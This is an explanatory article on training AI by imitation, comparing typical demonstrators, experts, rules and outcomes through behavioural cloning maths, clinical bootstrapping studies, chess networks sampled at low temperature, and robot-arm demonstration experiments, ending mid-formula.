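# Imitating typical people versus skilled experts when training AI for high-stakes decisions

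## What a system learns when it copies people

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recorded examples of people acting or judging. Engineers use it when they cannot write down exactly what a good decision is but can record people making decisions, such as when they steer a car, guide a robot arm, grade a scan for signs of disease, or rule on whether a post is hateful. Each recorded example is called a demonstration, and the person who gave it is the demonstrator. If the person only attaches an answer to a picture or a text, the usual terms are label and annotator, but the mathematics is the same. Training produces a learned policy, which maps situations to actions.

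A system trained to copy people learns their mistakes as well as their skills, so developers have to decide whose behaviour to record. Experts are scarcer and more expensive to record than ordinary people, and they can be hard to identify. Developers can also avoid imitation and train the system against written rules or measured results. The choice matters most where one wrong decision can injure someone, as in driving or medicine.

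### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model with adjustable parameters, choosing a loss function that measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded actions, and adjusting the parameters until the loss is small. The textbook assumes that the demonstrations come from experts, but the procedure includes no step to check this.

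Write s for a situation, a for an action, and π_θ(a|s) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to action a in situation s. Cloning picks the θ that maximises

Σ log π_θ(a|s), summed over every recorded pair (s, a).

A model that gave probability 0.5 to what the person did scores −0.69 on that recording, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.6. A model gets a high total score across all recordings by giving high probability to whatever people did often. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show that maximising this total is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the human's policy and the system's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

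The sum used in cloning includes no measure of how good each action was. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and a numerical reward, does include one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that multiplies each update to an action's log-probability by the total reward that followed, so an action with a negative total becomes less likely. Cloning in effect sets that multiplier to one for every recorded action, so a near miss counts the same as a perfect manoeuvre.

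### Why frequent behaviour wins

Suppose the recordings come from several people and there is no limit to how many there are. Fix one situation s. Demonstrator i chooses action a there with probability π_i(a|s), and supplies a share w_i(s) of all the recordings of that situation. Multiply each person's probability by their share, add up, and the result is how often action a occurs in the recordings. A log-probability score is highest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so a model flexible enough to match them ends up at

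π(a|s) = Σ_i w_i(s) π_i(a|s), where the shares w_i(s) add up to 1.

The learned policy is a weighted mixture of the demonstrators' policies, and each person's weight depends only on how much of the data they supplied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues derive the case of equal shares in *Transcendence* (2024). *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the version in which shares vary by situation.

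Suppose a developer trains a system to copy the five pharmacists at a hospital. Sometimes a new prescription clashes with a drug the patient already takes, and the pharmacist should phone the doctor before dispensing it. One careful pharmacist does this 95% of the time, and the other four do it 20% of the time. If all five handle equal numbers of these prescriptions, the system phones with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.35. But the careful pharmacist probably works more slowly. If she works at half the others' pace, her share of the recordings drops to one ninth, and the system's rate falls to 28%. If the manager then sends her 60% of these prescriptions, the rate rises to 65%, although no pharmacist has become more careful.

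Zhang and colleagues prove that with equal shares the mixture never does better than the best demonstrator, because its average reward is the average of theirs. With unequal shares, it can do better. Suppose one pharmacist is faultless with children's doses and another with adults', and each handles only those patients. A clone trained on both pharmacists would be faultless with children and adults.

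Many systems output a number, such as a steering angle, and developers train them on squared error instead of log-probability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that where demonstrators disagree, squared error favours the mean of their actions. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a system that outputs the mean steers straight into it.

Real recordings are also finite, which makes rare behaviour harder to learn. Parekh and colleagues show that the loss on one kind of behaviour can be as high as the overall loss divided by that behaviour's share of the data, which is a hundred times the overall loss for behaviour that fills 1% of the recordings. They tested the effect on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, using 63 demonstrations. When they cut one region from 21 demonstrations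 to 9 and raised the other two to 27, success in the cut region fell significantly. Bad demonstrators did not cause the fall, since a competent program supplied every demonstration. But the cut region also had fewer examples in absolute terms, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from its smaller share alone. The rare behaviour may be the part that matters for safety. Parekh and colleagues point out, for example, that driving data consist mostly of everyday road, with very few pedestrians stepping out from behind something.

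A cloned policy makes small errors, which lead it into situations its demonstrators never faced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* counts this mismatch, called covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. Copying only excellent demonstrators does not remove the problem and may worsen it, because people who seldom make mistakes seldom show how to recover from one. *Physical AI* warns that recordings of successful attempts may not be enough to teach recovery.

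### Noise and shared error

Suppose the four careless pharmacists made typing errors instead of all leaving out the same telephone call. Each enters the right dose 80% of the time, and the other 20% is scattered over many different wrong doses. The careful pharmacist is right 99% of the time. If all five contribute equally to the training data, the mixture puts about 84% on the right dose and a little on each wrong one. A system that drew its answers at random from this mixture would do worse than the careful pharmacist. One that always gave the most probable answer (sampling at low temperature) would be right every time, unlike any of the five pharmacists. But the same system would never make the telephone call, because in 65% of the recordings the pharmacist dispensed the drug without calling.

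Errors like the typing slips are noise. They vary from person to person or day to day, so pooling the judgements tends to cancel them out. Pooling doesn't remove a shared error like the missing call, which most demonstrators make in the same direction.

The difference shows up starkly in a majority vote. Let eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, each independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

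Σ C(11,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.92,

where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. Now give them a case that misleads them, so that each is right only 30% of the time. Swap the 0.7 and the 0.3 and the sum is about 0.08. The single judge has gone from 70% to 30%, and the panel from 92% to 8%. Adding more judges pushes the first figure towards certainty and the second towards zero. The first half of that is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

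Combining people's judgments can cancel out their individual errors, but it preserves the errors they share. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined doctors' independent lists of possible diagnoses into one weighted list. Groups as small as two beat individual doctors, and groups of non-specialists beat single specialists on cases from the specialists' own field, as one would expect if much of the error was noise. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found the opposite pattern in several cases. Most people they asked believed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg), so asking more people would not correct the mistake. They also asked art professionals to price twentieth-century works. For a $100,000 piece,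 the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and therefore leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter.

Prelec and colleagues have a remedy for this. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Over 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than choosing the majority answer. A developer who hires annotators could ask them for these predictions, but this isn't possible with existing recordings of driving.

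The 92% also depended on the judges being independent, and real judges rarely are. Their errors can coincide even if they never talk to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared noise or heat in the room as common causes. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, with each judge right 80% of the time, and 20% are misleading, with each judge right 30% of the time. The judges' average accuracy is still 70%, so anyone who measured only that would expect a panel of eleven to be right 92% of the time. The panel is right about 81% of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Even a million judges would be right only 80% of the time, which is the share of easy cases.

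*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on group problem-solving, proves that floor in general. As the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose vote split would fluctuate as much as a correlated panel's. With n voters and a correlation γ between any two of them, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), which never exceeds 1/γ. In the example, γ is about 0.19, so the eleven judges are equivalent to slightly fewer than four independent ones, and no panel of such judges is equivalent to more than about five. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns this into an estimate of accuracy. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time when the correlation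 is 0.1, and about 77% when it is 0.3.

When the people in the training data share an error, adding more recordings from similar people helps very little, but adding recordings from people who err in a different direction can help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the political scientist Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that negative dependence between groups of voters can raise the majority's accuracy even when some of them are poorly informed.

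### Four sources of instruction

There are four things a developer can train a system on, and each has its own conditions for working.

- Typical people will do if, in every kind of situation that matters, most of them act well or at least err in different directions.
- Experts will do if they really are better than other people at this particular task, if the developer can tell which of them are, and if they can supply enough recordings to cover the rare situations too.
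- Normative rules, meaning statements of what should be done such as traffic laws, clinical guidelines or a platform's content rules, will do if the rule is right and is precise enough that different people applying it to one case reach the same answer.
- Outcomes, such as whether a patient went on to have a heart attack, will do if someone records them for all the relevant cases, if they arrive in time to be useful, and if they are the thing people care about and not merely something that tends to accompany it.

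In practice, developers combine these approaches. Experts write a rule, annotators apply it, and developers use outcomes to decide which experts to trust. *Physical AI* recommends training with rewards when outcomes are easier to judge than actions are to label. This suits a robot learning to lift a cup, because it is easy to see whether the robot lifted the cup or dropped it. It works less well when the result takes ten years to appear, or when the action prevents anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise.

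These four sources also supply the reference standard, the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they score a finished system. If the same group of experts provides both the training labels and the reference standard, scoring cannot detect an error those experts share, because a system that reproduces the error is marked correct.

### Who counts as an expert

Training a system on experts requires identifying them first, and "expert" can mean at least three things: having credentials (a degree, a licence, years in the job), being recognised by peers, or performing well on tasks with known answers. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested the common assumption that these go together, using six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants briefly introduced themselves and rated how well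 they expected each other to do, from 0 to 10. They then answered between five and ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the answers and answered again.

Peer ratings correlated with years of experience in all six workshops, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. Their correlation with formal qualifications was statistically significant in only two workshops, and their correlation with accuracy was not significant in any, before or after discussion. Every group contained someone who was consistently among the more accurate, but the test identified that person and the ratings did not.

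This evidence against reputation is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The groups had 13 to 25 members and answered few questions, which is too little data to rule out a modest link, and most of the correlations were in the expected direction, with better-regarded people slightly closer to the truth. Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average did about as well as its best-regarded member or better, but they compared the average after discussion with the individual before it, which favours the group. The results still suggest that reputation is a poor way to pick out the best individual. Burgman and colleagues add that experience does improve judgement where feedback is quick and unambiguous, as it is for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right. Specialists who never learn how their cases turned out can work for thirty years without much correction.

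Developers also need to measure experts' performance to decide whether to pool them at all. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that doctors' pooled reading of spine X-rays was more accurate than any individual doctor's when the doctors were similarly skilled, but less accurate than the best doctor's when their skills differed widely. Finding out which situation applies requires scoring each doctor on cases with trustworthy answers. Without such cases, a developer can judge the doctors only by their credentials and reputation.

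## How formulas and chess programs beat the people they copy

A copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert, even when it is never told the correct answers. Psychologists discovered this long before engineers trained neural networks on human decisions. The classic demonstration is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists from their judgements of 861 psychiatric patients.

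### The psychologists and their formulas

The patients came from seven American hospitals and clinics, and each had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and rated the profiles from least to most psychotic. Clinicians at the time believed that judging a profile well depended on seeing how the scores combine. If they were right, a formula that merely adds up the scores should do badly.

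For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted the formula

rating ≈ c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁,

where x₁ to x₁₁ are the patient's scores. Least-squares regression chose the constant c and the weights w₁ to w₁₁ that brought the formula closest to that psychologist's own ratings. The true diagnoses played no part, so this was behavioural cloning with twelve adjustable numbers. Goldberg used the diagnoses only afterwards, to measure accuracy as the correlation between prediction and diagnosis, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect match.

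| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | .28 |
| Average formula copied from one psychologist | .31 |
| Formula copied from the pooled ratings | .33 |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
| Best psychologist | .39 |
| Best formula copied from one psychologist | .43 |
| Formula fitted to the true diagnoses | .46 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they predicted better than the psychologists 72% of the time. The gains were small, though, averaging .03 and never exceeding .07.

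Goldberg's explanation is that people have off days. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on Tuesday and on Friday, while a formula always gives it the same rating. An identity called the lens model equation shows how much this matters:

psychologist's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

formula's accuracy = G × R_e

R_e, here .46, is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula. G, which averaged .68, measures how good the psychologist's weights are by correlating the predictions of the psychologist's formula with those of the best one. R_s, which averaged .77, measures how closely the psychologist's actual ratings follow the psychologist's formula. C, about .08, shows whether the psychologist's departures from that formula contain real insight that a weighted sum cannot express.

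The average formula therefore scores .68 × .46, or about .31. For the psychologist, multiplying by .77 lowers this to .24, and the second term adds nearly .05, which gives roughly the .28 that Goldberg measured. So departing from their own formulas lowered the psychologists' score by about .07, and the insight in those departures made up a little under two thirds of that loss.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the noise, raising R_s to .89. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings did slightly worse than the ratings themselves, because it had little noise left to remove but still lost the insight. Averaging was the better method here, but it needed 29 people to read every profile.

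### Expertise or mere consistency

The formulas may have won because they kept each psychologist's expertise and dropped the noise, or perhaps almost any consistent formula would have won. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* tested these explanations by comparing the copied formulas with formulas whose weights were random in size but not in sign. If a higher score pointed towards psychosis, its weight was positive. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 such formulas for each of five prediction tasks, and also tried giving every score the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the right answers.

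| Task | People | Copied formulas | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
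| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as the copied ones or better in four of the five tasks, and equal weights beat the copied ones in all five. The copied weights clearly beat random ones only in the ellipse task, where people had learned an invented rule and heard the right answer after every attempt.

Random weights do so well because formulas with different weights tend to rank cases in much the same order. If X and Y are unrelated measurements on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. A formula copied from an expert keeps the expert's factors and their directions but replaces the expert's judgment in combining them.

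Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a harder version of the test on 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples from two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel replaced only the overall rating, using a weighted sum of the other seven. They drew random positive weights 10,000 times per sample, applying the same weights to every candidate in each run. The random formulas predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance better than the experts' overall ratings did in 77% of the runs in one sample and in every run in the other two.

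When they also drew new weights for each candidate, making the formula as inconsistent as possible, its accuracy fell by about half and the experts now beat it between 78% and 100% of the time. So the experts knew something about which qualities mattered, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from this knowledge. Some of the inconsistency was probably due to differences between psychologists. Each assessed only about 8 to 14 candidates on average, so a good candidate with a strict assessor could be rated below a poor candidate with a lenient one.

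### How far the result generalises

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, covers 259 prediction tasks from 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged .55, and that of the formulas copied from them averaged .64. Experts were no more accurate than novices, although they were more consistent once the analysis allowed for differences between the tasks. The 2008 journal version, which has the same title, covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

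The advantage shrinks when the person copied is an expert making a realistic decision. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, since decision-makers outside the laboratory rarely get either. The formula beat the person it copied in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of .07. But the gain was .12 over novices and only .03 over experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −.07 to .10, so copying an expert with a linear formula might not help at all.

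People who are already consistent gain little from a formula that copies their judgments. The formula had no advantage in the four weather-forecasting tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, where people soon learn whether they were right.

A formula's mathematical form can also be wrong for the task. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas copied from them classified 72% correctly. Goldberg later found that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled those ratios and refitted the formulas, and 72% of the new formulas beat the officer they were copied from. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

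For high-stakes decisions, the most serious objection is that formulas can miss rare warning signs, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken-leg" cues. A formula may predict very well that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. There is some evidence that experts notice these cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts' departures from their own formulas correlated .17 with what the best formula missed, compared with .03 for novices.

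Yu and Kuncel reply that such cues are rare and that people think they see them far too often, so over many cases the mistaken exceptions outweigh the justified ones. This is a fair reply if the aim is to rank job candidates, but it is weaker when one missed warning sign could kill someone, because a single disaster hardly changes a correlation over hundreds of cases.

### Making a chess network consistent

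A linear formula always gives the same answer for the same set of scores. A neural network trained to predict people's choices may not. If it picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned, it blunders as often as the players did.

Developers can remove much of this noise when they run the network, by sampling at a low temperature. Suppose the network gives move i the probability p_i. Sampling at temperature T replaces this with

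p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T), where the sum runs over all the possible moves.

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares. Three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add to 0.38, so the probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At T = 0.1, the first move's probability exceeds 0.99. As T approaches zero, the network always plays its most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players it learned from.

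The effect can be large when players make different mistakes. Suppose two players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite bad move, which is different for each player. A network trained equally on both assigns a 40% probability to the good move and 30% to each bad one. At a low temperature it always plays the good move, although each player chooses a bad one 60% of the time.

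Zhang and colleagues, whose proof about equal shares appeared in the previous section, tested this using real players' games. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the free chess site Lichess, whose 2023 records contain about a billion games. Each network received the games as plain text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. On this scale, a player should score about 93% against an opponent rated 450 points lower.

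Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 (the first is nearer 1450 in one passage of the paper). They lost this advantage over their caps when they drew moves from the unaltered probabilities. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

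Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the network capped at 1000 and found that the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders, and different players blunder in different positions.

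Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety in the players' moves. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, mainly openings and endgames, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choices than players up to 1300, who varied less than players up to 1000. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated player. Three networks are weak evidence for this. The two successful networks also stopped near 1500, so the ceiling may instead reflect the difficulty of playing from text without a board.

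### When voting helps

In the theory behind the experiment, sampling at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if, and only if, always choosing the demonstrators' most common action does. This assumes that every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the data and that there are enough data for the network to learn the true mixture of their choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a single demonstrator who usually acts perfectly but sometimes picks an action at random, which is close to Goldberg's account of a good psychologist on a bad day. It also holds for a group in which each member is perfect in one area and acts randomly in the others, provided the test covers at least two of those areas. In both cases the errors are scattered, so no wrong action is chosen as often as the right one.

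Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created scattered errors on purpose in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of people and places, along with simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the experts' statements. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. Each expert's false beliefs were independent random substitutions, so the true answer was usually the most common one even though only about 20% of the experts knew it. If 30 of the experts had shared a single false belief about a fact that only 20 of them knew, the model would have learned the false belief.

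Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and they describe a second route that doesn't rely on voting. It works when people mostly write about what they know, like the pharmacists who handled only children's or only adults' doses. They prove that with two demonstrators, it can work only if, across the test questions, whoever is better on a question also tends to supply more of the data on it. In their simulations, it worked even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

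They also describe a third route, combining what different people know. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model trained on both could name the person's country of birth, which neither expert could do alone.

When a developer chooses demonstrators, variety can help more than a modest difference in skill, provided their mistakes differ. Choosing the sampling temperature is also a safety decision. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if the most popular move is a blunder, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of blundering from 50% to 66%.

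### Maia, a chess program that keeps the mistakes

A developer may also want to keep the demonstrators' mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that predicts what a human player of a chosen strength would do. It too learns from Lichess games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes it as a family of nine networks, labelled from 1100 to 1900, each trained on players in one rating range. The usual measure of success is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program predicts the move the human played, so even a better move counts as an error if the human missed it.

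*Maia-2* (2024) reports that the networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 are much less accurate at predicting the moves of players of other strengths. Its single model takes both players' ratings as input and predicts human moves better than the older networks do at most levels of move quality, from good to poor. The model is intended for teaching, since a program that can predict a learner's mistakes could help correct them.

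High move-matching accuracy doesn't show that a program makes mistakes as often as people do. A program gets the highest possible score by always predicting the most common move, even if players blunder in that position a third of the time. Anyone building a driving simulator with realistic human drivers would have to measure error rates separately, by comparing how often simulated and real drivers make each kind of error.

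### Errors that everyone shares

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that flawed demonstrations limit what imitation can achieve, even when the imitation is perfect. The chess results show that this limit can be above the best demonstrator's level when the flaws are noise. But the argument holds for flaws that the demonstrators share. Goldberg's article quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about how much some piece of information matters, the formula copied from them will have it too.

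In Goldberg's data, the formula copied from the pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists was perfectly consistent, but its correlation with the diagnoses was only .33. The formula fitted to the diagnoses used the same 11 scores and reached .46. Two linear formulas on the same scores can differ only in their weights, so the whole gap comes from errors in the psychologists' collective weights.

A study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, shows the same thing with a firmer outcome, survival time. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, recorded nine features of each, and rated how severe the disease was. Dawes reports that the severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula built to imitate the ratings did no better, according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures. But a formula fitted to the survival times did predict survival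 from the features the pathologists had recorded, which means they had noticed the right features but misjudged what those features implied.

In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the game of Go to compare copying people with learning from results. They trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players on an online Go server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

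Sampling the human-trained network at a low temperature could not have produced moves that strong players hardly ever make, because a low temperature makes rare moves even rarer. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their own chess networks, whose gains came from removing errors and give no evidence of solutions beyond human ability. Self-play can find such solutions. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess, contains knowledge that people did not have, and that researchers have taught some of it to human players.

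Self-play works for board games because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. A hospital cannot try out treatments that way, and a suicide-prevention centre, one of Goldberg's examples, may never learn what happened to most of its callers. Goldberg proposed copying the expert for these situations, where nobody has reliable records of outcomes. Copying can make one person's judgement consistent or pool the judgement of several, but it cannot correct a mistake that they all make. Where good records exist, Goldberg advised fitting the formula to them and leaving the experts to look for new things worth measuring.

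## Robot arms trained by skilled and unskilled operators

Researchers training robot arms can choose the demonstrators, give them all the same task and count how often the trained robot succeeds, whereas chess databases contain games by whoever happened to play. The best-known comparison of this kind uses robomimic, a set of recordings and tests that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) published with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*.

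### The robomimic comparison

Six people steered simulated robot arms over the internet, using smartphones as controllers. Two were experienced ("better"), two were adequate and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Each recorded 50 demonstrations of a task, and one proficient operator separately recorded 200. In the Lift task, the arm picks up a cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer from one to the other, so pairs of operators recorded it.

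Mandlekar and colleagues trained networks on these recordings by behavioural cloning. One network received only the current situation as input, and another also had a memory of the last few moments. The operators' skill made little difference on Lift and Can, which were easier than Square. The network with memory succeeded in every trial of both easier tasks, whether it had learned from the proficient operator or from the group of six.

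| Recordings of the Square task | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two worse operators | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from the two adequate operators | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from the two better operators | 59% | 66% |
| 100 from the better and 100 from the worse | 47% | 73% |
| 100 from the better and 100 from the adequate | 57% | 74% |
| 300 from all six | 53% | 78% |
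| 200 from the proficient operator | 79% | 84% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, counting only the best version of the network from each. A developer who could not test every version on a robot would probably do worse.

Adding the worse operators' recordings to those of the better operators lowered the success rate of the network without memory from 59% to 47%, but raised that of the network with memory from 66% to 73%. So whether poor demonstrations do harm depends partly on the network being trained. Good demonstrations still helped more. Increasing the number of the proficient operator's recordings from 100 to 200 raised the success rate of the network with memory from 67% to 84%.

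### Skill and inconsistency

Some of the group of six were less skilled than the proficient operator, and its members did the task differently from one another. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that both differences lowered success. Comparing their results for datasets of the same size roughly separates the two effects.

A hundred recordings from one proficient operator gave 67% success on Square, and a hundred from the two better operators gave 66%, so using two skilled people instead of one made almost no difference. Replacing the two better operators with the two worse ones kept the number of people the same but lowered success by 27 percentage points. However, each of the worse operators was probably also less consistent from one recording to the next. They took 357 time steps on average to fit the nut, compared with 185 for the better pair, and their times varied much more.

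Inconsistent demonstrations do more damage when the network can output only one movement. The networks in the table could propose several different movements and give each a probability. When Mandlekar and colleagues limited the network with memory to a single movement, its success on Square fell from 78% to 58% with the six operators' data, but only from 84% to 82% with the proficient operator's. The limited network averages conflicting demonstrations, like the driver who averages left and right and hits the obstacle. On Transport, the same change reduced success from 65% to 27% with the mixed group's data. But it hardly affected success on Transport when the network learned from camera images, so the size of the effect depends on more than who gave the demonstrations.

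### How copying errors grow

A robot arm makes hundreds of small decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the loss from an imitator's mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that its demonstrator also met. A task has T steps. If the first mistake comes at step t, the arm may end up somewhere no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

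ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the worst case is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 for a copy that could always recover. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the worst case to about 20. Clumsy demonstrations also raise it because they are longer. The worse operators took 2.4 times as many steps on the nut task as the proficient operator, so at the same ε the worst case for a copy of them is more than five times as high.

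One remedy is to train the copy in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In Ross and Bagnell's methods, the expert controls the system at first and the copy gradually takes over. In later methods, the copy acts and the expert says what it should have done. If the task allows recovery, the expected loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. The expert has to be available during training, so old recordings aren't enough.

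Theorists showed in 2024 that the quadratic growth comes partly from how one measures the copying error. Let p be the probability that the copy departs from its demonstrator at some point in a run, and R the most reward a run can earn. The expected loss is at most p × R. The older argument bounds p by Tε and allows one unit of reward per step, so R = T and the bound on the loss is T²ε. But training on log-probability, the score that cloning maximises, limits p directly. With n demonstrations, p shrinks in proportion to 1/n, regardless of T. If the robot earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 however long the task is, so a longer task need not require more demonstrations.

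This result assumes that the network can match the demonstrator, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the guaranteed loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator, so a perfect copy of a bad operator satisfies it.

### Filtering and weighting by results

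The simplest way to avoid copying bad operators is to score each run, discard the low-scoring runs and imitate the rest. Robomimic includes a test of this in which an experienced operator recorded 100 pairs of demonstrations of the Can task. Both demonstrations in a pair started from the same position, but the operator put the can in the bin in one and tossed it away in the other. The network with memory succeeded 70% of the time when trained on all 200 demonstrations, and 97% of the time when trained on 100 good recordings of the same task.

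Mandlekar and colleagues also gave the success labels to two reinforcement learning algorithms designed for recorded data. They scored only 45% and 6%. Using the labels to delete data was enough to solve the problem, but the more sophisticated algorithms of the time could not use the labels well on human data.

Deleting whole runs is crude. An arm that does nine things right and then drops the hammer loses all nine, while a run with a lucky recovery keeps its fumble. A finer method weights each action by its advantage A, meaning how much better things went after that action than one would have expected beforehand. The developer maximises

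Σ exp(A/β) × log π_θ(a|s),

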